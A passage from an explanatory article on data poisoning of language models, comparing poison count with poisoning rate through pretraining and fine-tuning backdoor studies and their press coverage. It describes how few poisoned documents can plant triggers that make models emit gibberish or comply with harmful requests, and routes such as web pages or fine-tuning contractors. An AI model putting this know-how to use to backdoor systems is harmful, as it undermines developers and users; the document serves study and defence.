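# Poison count versus poisoning rate in language model training

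## Two ways to measure a poisoning attack

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through the data it learns from. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, face this risk in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Developers collect much of that corpus from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker who gets some text into it may be able to change what the model does.

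Such an attacker can try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger is often a rare string, but it can be any feature of the text. A backdoored model behaves normally on all other inputs, so routine testing tends to miss the problem. A denial-of-service backdoor, for example, makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

The size of a poisoning attack can be measured as a percentage of the training data or as a number of poisoned documents. For years most researchers used the percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The choice of unit matters because training datasets keep growing, which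 makes an attack harder if it needs a fixed percentage of the data but gives no protection if it needs a fixed number of documents.

### Counts, rates and thresholds

If a training set has n items and an attacker supplied or altered N of them, the poison count is N and the poisoning rate is N/n. The other items are clean data.

The usual measure of a backdoor's success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. A model that misbehaves on every input would also have a high ASR, so careful researchers also report clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar but wrong trigger.

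The count threshold is the smallest poison count at which an attack reaches a chosen success rate in a given setup. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset). The backdoor's effect rose above statistical noise at 15 poisoned examples, and the backdoor worked on about half of triggered inputs at 19 and more than 90% at 23. The choice of success rate therefore moves the threshold by only a few examples in this setup, but thresholds from different datasets are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

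Researchers must also choose whether to count documents or tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The poisoned documents in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model. The rate by document count would be different unless clean documents had the same average length. A document count also doesn't measure the attacker's effort very well. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pointed out in its own account that an attacker sure of getting one page into the corpus could make that page longer. Experiments would be needed to show whether one very long page would be as effective as 250 ordinary ones.

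The answer may depend on gradient steps, each of which is one update of the model's weights computed from one batch of training examples. Pythia, an open family of models that Souly and colleagues used for smaller experiments, trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences. If 250 poisoned sequences fall at random into such a run, nearly every one lands in a different batch, so the poison affects about 250 updates. An attacker who packs 512 poisoned sequences into a single batch uses about twice as many sequences but affects only one update. Souly and colleagues found that attacks with densely packed batches needed more poisoned samples, and they suspect that the number of updates containing poison matters in its own right. When poison is scattered thinly through a web corpus, the number of poisoned documents is nearly the same as the number of poisoned steps, so the document count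 is a reasonable shorthand.

Rates have a similar problem, because a percentage is nearly useless for comparing papers unless its denominator is stated. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) uses both a "poison-rate", the share of one image class that the attacker replaces, and an "effective-poisoning-rate", the share of the whole training set. With ten classes of equal size, an attack with a poison-rate of 10% has an effective-poisoning-rate of 1%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses the share of the target class for some of its attacks but not for others.

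### The question as an exponent

Suppose the count threshold N* grows as some power of the dataset size:

N* = c · nᵃ

Here c is a constant that depends on the attack, the model and the training procedure. Under the rate hypothesis, a = 1, so the threshold is a fixed share of the data and doubling the clean data doubles the poison an attacker needs. Under the count hypothesis, a = 0, so doubling the clean data doesn't change the amount of poison needed, and the rate at the threshold falls in proportion to 1/n. Values in between are also possible. With a = 0.5, a hundredfold larger corpus requires ten times as much poison, so the count rises while the rate falls. The formula also allows a negative a, in which case adding clean data would reduce the amount of poison needed.

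Two thresholds measured at different dataset sizes give an estimate:

a = log(N₂*/N₁*) / log(n₂/n₁)

The denominator is why the question needed expensive experiments. If the larger dataset is only twice the size of the smaller, the two hypotheses predict thresholds that differ by a factor of two, and random variation between training runs or wide gaps between the poison counts tested can easily hide that difference. With a twentyfold range, the predictions differ by a factor of twenty. A power law is only a convenient description. A threshold that grew with the logarithm of n would look like a power law with a small a over any affordable range of dataset sizes.

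### How percentages became the standard unit

Much of the early theory concerned attackers who want to spoil a model's accuracy in general, and for that problem the percentage falls straight out of the mathematics. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered a defender who removes outliers and then fits a classifier to what is left. The attacker adds εn poisoned points to n clean ones. (Their ε is a share of the clean data, so ε = 30% makes up about 23% of the combined set.) For any candidate model, they bounded the worst-case loss by

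average loss on the clean data + ε × the largest loss that one permitted point can cause

Each point has a weight of 1/n in the average and there are εn poisoned points, so n cancels and the poison term depends on the fraction of poison, not the size of the dataset. The damage at a given fraction varied a lot. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 23%, while on two image datasets with an idealised defence that knew the true centre of each class, even 30% left the error at 4% or less.

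Later theory made the rate hypothesis more precise. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, studied an attacker who knows which input the model will face and corrupts the training set so that the model gets it wrong. They proved that if the number of corrupted examples grows more slowly than the dataset, any problem that is learnable without an attacker stays learnable. If it grows in proportion to the dataset, the attacker can defeat every learner on some problems. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that if the most data-efficient method needs k clean examples to get an input right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly n/k poisoned examples in a dataset of size n. Their intuition is that k examples drawn at random from a dataset with that much poison would probably include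 some of it. They proved the relation for several idealised tasks.

These results give a = 1 for the best possible learner, which may work very differently from ordinary training. For example, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a defence that splits the data into many pieces, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example can spoil only one vote, and more data allows more pieces, so the attacker has to spoil more votes. Nobody pretrains a large language model that way. Ordinary training fits one model to all the data, and the theorems don't determine how that model's threshold changes with n. Even a = 0 would be consistent with them.

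Image classification reinforced the habit of reporting percentages because its standard datasets have fixed sizes, so a percentage always corresponds to the same number of images. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an influential demonstration of backdoors in neural networks, remarked that poisoning research typically assumed an attacker with influence over "some fixed proportion of the training data". Their first case study used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, where 10% is 6,000 images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still follows the convention, reporting MNIST backdoors at rates from 5% to 20%, with an ASR of at least 96.7% in every condition. There was also a security reason for using rates. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work mostly kept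 to rates of 5% or lower because a low rate represents an outsider who has to avoid alerting the model's builder.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), one of the papers that defined backdoor poisoning, already measured its attacks by the number of poisoned samples. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues criticized the percentage, calling it the standard budget measure and "not a useful metric for comparisons". They held the rate at 1% while changing the size of an image dataset. Success should have stayed constant if it depended on the rate, and risen as the dataset grew if it depended on the count. It changed a good deal, but with no consistent trend across the four attacks. The test therefore discredited the percentage but didn't show that a count was better, and it is weak evidence about text because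 the attacks relied on subtly altered images.

Pretraining research inherited the percentage anyway. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models from 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and gave the attacker 0.1% of the corpus, counted in tokens. They argued that this was within reach: by an earlier estimate an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus from which they drew their training text, so that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of that corpus. For the denial-of-service backdoor they also tried lower rates, and it still worked at 0.001%. Every model, though, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. At that size 0.001% is always 1 million tokens, and the experiment could not have told a rate from a count however it came out. (The 1 million is not far from the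 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.)

### Why growing models separate the hypotheses

For some years, the difference between poison count and poisoning rate was hard to see in large models because developers were making models bigger without enlarging the training corpus. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) listed the largest models of the day, and four of them, with 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, had each trained on between 270 and 300 billion tokens. With corpora of such similar size, 0.1% of the corpus is about the same amount of text for every model.

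Hoffmann and colleagues showed that this was a poor use of computing power. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the final error, or loss, with a formula:

loss = E + A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. The cost of training is roughly proportional to P × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can increase one only by reducing the other. The loss is lowest when αA/Pᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the fitted exponents are nearly equal. When they are equal, the condition reduces to D/P = (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the budget. With α at about 0.35 and B at about 2.85 times A, this ratio is about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction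 with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which outperformed models several times its size. A model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter is therefore called Chinchilla-optimal.

Under this rule the corpus grows in proportion to the model, so the two hypotheses predict different numbers of poisoned documents. The Chinchilla-optimal corpus for a model with 13 billion parameters is 260 billion tokens. An attacker who must poison 0.1% of it needs 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. At the same rate, the attacker needs about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and more than 830,000 for Chinchilla itself. Souly and colleagues argue that such volumes are unrealistic, and that the percentage assumption therefore implies a threat that shrinks as models grow. Under the count hypothesis, the attacker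 needs the same few hundred documents at any model size.

The comparison does not depend on starting from 0.1%. Suppose that 250 documents are just enough for the 600-million-parameter model, a rate of 0.0035% by tokens. The exponent then fixes what each larger model should require:

| Parameters | Chinchilla-optimal corpus (tokens) | Documents if a = 0 | Documents if a = 0.5 | Documents if a = 1 |
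|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 250 | about 850 | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | about 1,160 | about 5,400 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 250 | about 2,700 | about 29,000 |

Many developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they deliberately overtrain small models because small models are cheap to run. This widens the range of n further, even among models of the same size.

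Along the Chinchilla line, by contrast, the model and the corpus grow together, so an exponent measured there mixes two effects. More clean data might dilute the poison, raising the threshold, while a larger model might learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues note, lowering it. A flat threshold could therefore mean either that dilution does not matter or that the two effects cancel. An attacker deciding whether to target the next, larger model does not need to know which is true, but explaining the result requires separating the effects by varying the corpus while holding the model's size fixed.

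## Pretraining from scratch with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues tested the two hypotheses by training 72 language models from scratch and trying to plant the same backdoor in each. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Every size got a Chinchilla-optimal corpus, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest, and the two smaller sizes also got corpora of half and double that length. This makes eight pairings of model and corpus. The researchers trained each pairing with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated every run with three random seeds. (A seed sets the chance elements of a run, such as the model's starting weights.)

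The experiments used only three poison counts because of the compute required. The 72 runs trained on about 5.2 trillion tokens in total, and each additional count would have added 1.7 trillion.

The researchers inserted the poisoned documents directly into the training data at random positions. A real attacker would first have to get documents through a developer's collection and filtering, so the counts here refer to documents that the model trains on.

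### The backdoor and the measure

The backdoor was the denial-of-service attack that Zhang and colleagues had used a year earlier. In each poisoned document, random text follows the trigger, so a model that learns to predict these documents learns to produce random text after the trigger.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor behaviour because it is abnormal at every stage of training, so they could test for it at any point in pretraining. Many of the more worrying backdoors can't be tested this early. If a backdoor is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, for example, nobody can tell whether it works until the developer has taught the model to refuse them, because a model without safety training will continue harmful text anyway. But producing gibberish is about as simple as a backdoor behaviour can be. The researchers class it among the "trivial" cases, in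 which the trigger merely makes the model's distribution of text collapse.

To measure the damage they used perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln pᵢ)

T is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability given to the i-th token. A perplexity of 30 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 30 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts that it had not seen in training, once unchanged and once with the trigger added at the end, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text. They chose this threshold by judgement, but a threshold of 100 or 150 would have given the same results, because perplexity never rose sharply in the failed runs and ended more than 200 above normal in the successful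 ones.

The measure is an average over prompts, not an ASR, so a rise of 200 could mean that every continuation was somewhat scrambled or that some were pure noise while others were fine. The researchers also didn't report near-trigger accuracy for these 72 models, although they did for their smaller pretraining and fine-tuning experiments. The comparison with untriggered text shows that the models wrote normally without the trigger, but not how they would react to a string that merely resembles it.

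### 100 documents failed and 250 worked

The attack failed for every model and corpus with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at all four model sizes with 250 and with 500.

Poisoning raised perplexity by similar amounts in most models. In Anthropic's published curves, the 2-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter models trained with 250 poisoned documents finished with perplexity roughly 400 to 500 above normal, while the 600-million-parameter model finished only about 240 above. With 500 documents, all four finished between about 355 and 460 above normal, so doubling the number of poisoned documents brought the smallest model level with the others but didn't make the larger ones worse.

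The timing is more informative than the final values. Since the poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, a model that has finished 60% of a run with 250 of them has trained on about 150, whatever its size. By then, the smallest model has also trained on about 7 billion tokens of clean text, and the largest on about 156 billion. If clean text diluted the poison as the rate hypothesis requires, the large models should have lagged far behind the small ones.

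With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb after about 110 of them in the 2-billion-parameter model, about 140 to 150 in the 7- and 13-billion models, and about 190 in the 600-million model. These counts are rough because they are the published percentages of training multiplied by 250. The smallest model was the last to pick up the backdoor, even though it had the least clean text to dilute the poison. With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity stayed normal in every model until 100 to 125 of them had appeared in training, then climbed steeply in all four together.

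### What the comparison rules out

Under the rate hypothesis, the attack works only if the poisoned share of the corpus exceeds some threshold. The table gives the poisoned share of tokens in each pairing, assuming poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens. One part per million is 0.0001%.

| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | 100 documents, all failed (parts per million) | 250 documents, all worked (parts per million) |
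|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 28 | 70 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 7 | 18 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 8.4 | 21 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.2 | 11 |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.65 | 1.6 |

No single threshold for the poisoning rate explains these results. Poisoning failed at 28 parts per million in the smallest corpus but worked at 1.6 parts per million, a rate 17 times lower, in the largest.

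That comparison changes both the model and the corpus, so it can't rule out that each model size has its own critical rate, which is lower for larger models. The half and double corpora test this by varying the corpus size for the same model size. For the 600-million-parameter model, poisoning failed at 28 parts per million in the 6-billion-token corpus but succeeded at 18 in the 24-billion-token corpus. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it failed at 8.4 parts per million and succeeded at 5.3. Within each model size, only the poison count separates the failures from the successes.

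The evidence against a fixed rate is therefore good, but the evidence that the threshold doesn't change is weaker. The final results show only that the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents in each pairing. It could be 110 in one pairing and 240 in another, and the 72 runs would have come out the same.

The exponent a from the previous section makes this precise. If 100 documents fail and 250 succeed at both ends of a range of corpus sizes, the two thresholds can differ by a factor of at most 2.5. Across the Chinchilla-optimal models the corpus grows by a factor of about 22, so

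|a| < log 2.5 / log 22 ≈ 0.3

At a fixed model size the corpus grows only fourfold, and the bound is much looser:

|a| < log 2.5 / log 4 ≈ 0.66

The fixed-size runs exclude a = 1, which would have quadrupled the threshold, but not a = 0.5, which would have doubled it. The headline comparison gives a tighter bound, but on the combined effect of a larger corpus and a larger model. If the threshold is N* = c · nᵃ · Pᵇ, where P is the number of parameters and n grows in proportion to P, that comparison bounds a + b. A perfectly flat result is therefore compatible with a = 0.5 if b = −0.5. Souly and colleagues note that if clean data has even a small dampening effect, their results imply that larger models are easier to poison.

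The curves during training slightly narrow the possible range of a. For the 600-million-parameter model, Anthropic's plots show the attack's effect climbing at roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in all three corpora. If the true onset was within that range each time, a would be at most about 0.37. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the range is about 100 to 200, again in all three corpora. These ranges are weak evidence because they are read off plots and each line is based on only three seeds.

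Two of the configurations also allow a comparison of model sizes with roughly the same amount of training data. The 600-million-parameter model's double corpus has 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model's half corpus has 20 billion. Judging by the same bands, the larger model learned the backdoor somewhat earlier. This would be expected if a larger model makes the attack easier, but the bands overlap and the difference could be noise.

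The result is similar when the poison is packed more densely. A run with 500 poisoned documents reaches its 150th after half as much clean text as a run with 250. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had only one corpus each, so this twofold difference is the only variation in clean data at those sizes, and the two sets of curves rise at nearly the same number of poisoned documents. The smallest model fits this pattern less well. Its curves began to rise after about 190 documents in the runs with 250, while in the runs with 500 the curves for all four models began to rise at 100 to 125. Clean data may dilute the poison somewhat in the smallest model, or the difference may come from chance variation across a few seeds or from the stage of training at which the documents arrived.

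Whether a is 0 or 0.3 does not matter very much for a developer moving up the Chinchilla line. If the combined exponent were as high as 0.3 and the power law held, a corpus a hundred times larger than the 13-billion-parameter model's would need about 1,000 poisoned documents instead of 250, compared with 25,000 under the rate hypothesis. The uncertainty matters more away from that line. For someone who trains a small model on ten times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, the extra text gives no protection if a = 0, but roughly triples the threshold if a = 0.5. The 72 runs are consistent with both possibilities. Testing a few more poison counts between 100 and 250, or a much wider range of corpus sizes for one model, would do more to settle the question than adding another model size on the same line.

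### From 13 billion parameters to "any size"

Anthropic limited the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. It said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work had found harder to plant than gibberish. The limit on size is serious because Chinchilla, a 2022 model, had five times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment.

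Souly and colleagues make a bolder claim in their conclusion, writing that "attacks do not become harder as models scale up; instead, they become easier". They reason that the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant, while the number of places to plant them grows in proportion to the training data.

The first premise doesn't have to be exactly true, because for any a below 1, the attacker needs a shrinking share of those places as the corpus grows.

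The second premise, that each poisoned document becomes likelier to get in as the corpus grows, is less certain, and the 72 runs did not test it because the researchers inserted the poison themselves. Writing 250 documents takes the same work whatever the size of the corpus, so the attack becomes easier in practice only if this premise holds. Anthropic remarked that attackers were already limited mainly by getting text they control into a training set, and less by the exact number of examples. If that's right, the experiment removes a protection developers thought they had, the size of the corpus, but does not reduce the attacker's main difficulty. The runs support the claim that the attack gets no harder with scale, for this backdoor and up to 13 billion parameters, but the claim that it gets easier is a forecast.

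Some of the public accounts that left out the study's limits came from the researchers themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* limited its claim to the models the team had tested, for all of which 250 documents sufficed, and said attacks "could be more feasible" than people had believed. On an Oxford research group's website, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, two of Souly's co-authors, wrote that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors* carried the same sentence but added the team's caveat, missing from the Oxford notice, that such a narrow backdoor is unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The Independent quoted two more co-authors, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris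 Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, who also gave the figure as about 250 regardless of size.

Journalists went further. In *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, Nolan (2025) told Fortune's readers that the same few files had affected both small models and "the largest models on the market", though the team had not tested any of the largest models. Nolan did report that the gibberish test was harmless and unlikely to matter for frontier models. Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) overstates the result in its title, though the article makes clear that gibberish was the only behaviour tested.

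Besides exaggerating, TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* wrongly listed Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models that began producing nonsense at 250 documents. The team used those two in separate experiments, in which it fine-tuned existing models and planted different backdoors. A reader would conclude that the 250-document result applied to a widely used commercial system. A year later, Anand (2026) wrote in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that no more than 250 documents are enough to open a backdoor in "a large language model", without specifying which models or which backdoor.

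Mavroudis told Nolan that defenders should stop relying on the size of a dataset to protect them. This advice follows from the experiment even if the threshold rises slowly with scale.

### Later work

Fourteen months after publication, nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, with models pretrained from scratch on a corpus that grows with them, or published a direct rebuttal. The nearest thing to a follow-up is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by Hu, Hu and colleagues, including Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini from the 2025 paper. They pretrained models of 600 million to 4 billion parameters and tried to plant a much harder behaviour, a harmful action by a software agent. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the runs can't separate the effect of poison count from that of poisoning rate.

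The results of Hu and colleagues show that the 250-document figure is a poor guide to how much poison another behaviour requires. In the sparsest run they highlight, the poison made up 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 500,000 tokens spread over 2,500 documents. That is slightly more tokens than the 250 gibberish documents contained. After the full course of post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model showed the planted behaviour on 1.4% of triggered prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced it. This was a single run, and the post-training makes it a harsher test than the 72 models faced.

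Support for the hypothesis that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the data, has come mainly from fine-tuning, where runs take less compute. The 2025 paper's own fine-tuning experiments point the same way. *SilentCall* (2026), which tested a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter agent across 161 runs, also found that the number mattered and the share did not. However, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. These counts are at least three times 250, which is a good reason not to treat 250 as a constant. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fits the hypothesis less well, since in its fine-tuning runs the amount of clean data changed the strength of the effect while the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

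Other researchers have nonetheless begun to base estimates on the figure of 250 documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) assumes an attacker must get 250 documents into the final corpus, and divides that number by the inclusion probability (the chance that a text placed on the web ends up there) to estimate how many web pages the attacker would have to tamper with. The calculation is sound for a gibberish backdoor in a model of the tested sizes, but a behaviour that needs 1,000 poisoned documents would require four times as many pages.

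## Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

Widening the fourfold range of corpus sizes in the pretraining runs would have required training on trillions of extra tokens. Fine-tuning takes much less compute because it starts from a finished model and may need only a thousand examples. Souly and colleagues could therefore keep the same model and increase the clean data a hundredfold, from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

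The attacker in this setting supplies fine-tuning data. Developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of tampering with web pages.

### Counts from earlier fine-tuning studies

Some researchers had already reported their fine-tuning attacks by the number of poisoned examples. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, added 20 to 400 poisoned examples to a training set of roughly 5,000. The backdoor made a model classify negative texts as positive whenever they mentioned a chosen name. With 100 mislabeled poisoned examples, the model made this mistake on 92.8% of negative test texts from tasks it had not trained on. Poison with correct labels is harder for a human checker to spot, but it worked less well. It had little effect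 with fewer than 100 examples, and the error rate was 55.6% with 100 and 77.6% with 400.

These counts are not directly comparable with later ones, because Wan and colleagues trained the model on each poisoned example ten times, once in each pass through the training set. When they stopped after two passes, the same 100 examples caused the mistake on only 21.4% of texts.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, as part of *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. They tried 100, 200, 300 and 400 poisoned examples with three kinds of trigger. The attack success rate was between 81% and 86% at 100 examples and between 88% and 95% at 400. The threshold for 80% success was therefore below the smallest count they tried.

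Neither study tested whether the count would stay the same with more clean data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the source of the threshold of about 20 examples mentioned earlier, didn't test this either. Its clean set always had 546 examples, so 23 poisoned examples were always about 4% of the data, and either the count or the rate could have mattered.

### Language switching in GPT-3.5

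The cleanest test of dilution during fine-tuning used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that outsiders can fine-tune only through the company's interface. The backdoor made the model answer an English question in German when the trigger was present. Souly and colleagues built datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs and poisoned a chosen number of pairs at random positions. The other pairs had English questions and answers. Each run passed over the data once.

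The fine-tuning experiments also used a batch size of one, so each example produced its own gradient step. The number of poisoned examples therefore equaled the number of poisoned updates, which removes an ambiguity in the pretraining results.

At all three dataset sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Those counts are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. If success had depended on the poisoning rate, and 50 examples were enough in the smallest dataset, the largest would have needed 5,000.

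The result also gives a much tighter bound on the exponent a. The thresholds at the two extremes can differ by a factor of at most 90/50, so

|a| ≤ log(90/50) / log(100) ≈ 0.13

The corresponding bound from the pretraining runs at a fixed model size was 0.66. At a = 0.13, a hundredfold increase in data would raise the threshold by about 80%.

Most conditions had two runs, and those near the threshold had three. The largest dataset had two runs at the critical counts and one at the others. With so few runs, the measured thresholds could easily be off by ten or twenty examples, which would somewhat loosen the bound on *a* but could not bring it anywhere near 1.

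The clean data was also less varied than a web corpus, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, since it came from only two collections of questions. In one respect this made the test more demanding, because every clean example was of the same kind as the poisoned ones and showed the model answering in English, the behaviour the attacker wanted to change. In the experiments of *Homeopathic Learning*, however, clean examples with the same task and format sometimes strengthened a backdoor, though one might expect them to weaken it.

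### Harmful requests and the matched refusals

The other backdoor was more dangerous. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests in general but comply when the trigger followed the request. The datasets contained three kinds of example:

- ordinary harmless instructions with helpful answers
- harmful requests without the trigger, which the model should refuse
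- poisoned examples, in which a harmful request came with the trigger and a compliant answer

They ran every condition five times, each with one pass over the data, and used another language model to judge whether the answers complied. ASR rose with the number of poisoned examples and barely changed with the size of the dataset. The same experiment on GPT-3.5 gave the same pattern, but GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. The service may train only a small add-on to the model or use different training settings, and the models also differ in size.

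A detail of the design limits what these runs can show about dilution. The number of refused harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so only the ordinary instructions grew with the dataset. With 100 poisoned examples, the datasets looked like this:

| Total examples | Ordinary instructions | Harmful requests, refused | Poisoned examples | Poisoned share of all data | Poisoned share of harmful requests |
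|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 100 | 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,800 | 100 | 100 | 0.1% | 50% |

The poisoned share of the whole dataset falls a hundredfold, but the poisoned share of the harmful requests stays at one half. A model probably learns how to treat harmful requests mostly from examples of harmful requests, so an extra 90,000 ordinary instructions should have little effect. If the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the harmful requests, the result would be just as flat. The Llama runs are good evidence that success doesn't depend on the poisoning rate over the whole dataset, but they don't test whether it depends on the rate among harmful requests.

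The matching also means that the poison count never varied by itself. A dataset with 100 poisoned examples had 80 more refusals than a dataset with 20, so the published curves strictly show ASR against the number of matched pairs. The added refusals might weaken the backdoor, because they are examples of the model declining harmful requests, or strengthen it, because they show that the trigger is the only difference between a request to refuse and a request to answer.

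A direct test would hold the poisoned examples at 100 and raise the refusals from 100 to 10,000. This is close to a real developer's situation, since developers write safety data without knowing how much poison an attacker has contributed and have no reason to match it. Souly and colleagues do not report such a comparison for mixed data. Li and colleagues also used equal numbers, with 400 poisoned requests and 400 refusals in the setup they describe, so their results don't provide this comparison either.

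The German runs are the better evidence so far that adding relevant clean data doesn't dilute the poison, but they tested a harmless behaviour. For harmful compliance, the claim that only the number of poisoned examples matters is based on adding a different kind of data. Both sets of runs scattered the poison randomly through the dataset, and the results changed when the researchers put it all at the beginning or the end.

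### Behaviour without the right trigger

In the Llama experiments, behaving normally meant refusing a harmful request. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high as the researchers varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data.

The paper gives exact figures for one poisoned model, picked at random from those fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and refused all of those without it. With a wrong trigger it refused 93%, so about one request in fourteen still got a harmful answer.

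The researchers also checked whether poisoning had made the same model worse in general, using 100 questions from each of several standard tests. The comparison includes a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no poison:

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science questions, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Harder school science questions, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
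| Everyday physical reasoning, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless questions that sound harmful, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Fine-tuning damaged the model a good deal, but the poisoned model scored higher than the clean one on all three knowledge tests, possibly because its training data was more varied. Part of the drop in scores is an artefact of the tests, which ask for the letter of the right answer, while the fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers. The poisoned model refused more harmless questions, but the ten-point gap may be chance, since there were only 100 questions. A developer comparing the two fine-tuned models on these scores would have no clear sign that one had a backdoor.

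### A threshold that grows as log log n

Souly and colleagues also looked for a formula that links ASR to the poison count N and the dataset size n. They used symbolic regression, which searches over many possible formulas instead of fitting the constants of one chosen in advance. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 the search produced

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^N)

Without poison, N is 0, the exponent is 1 and ASR is 2/n. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 10%, and ASR approaches 100% as the exponent approaches zero. Dataset size affects only the starting ASR, which is 0.2% for 1,000 examples and 0.002% for 100,000.

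Solving for N gives the count needed for a chosen success rate:

N = ln[ ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR) ] / ln(1/0.9)

The dataset size sits inside two logarithms, so the required count grows as log log n. For 80% success, the expression simplifies to about 14.2 + 9.5 × ln ln(n/2). Adding another 6.6 examples to the requirement takes a doubling of ln(n/2), which means roughly squaring the size of the dataset. The table compares this with a fixed rate that starts from the same point:

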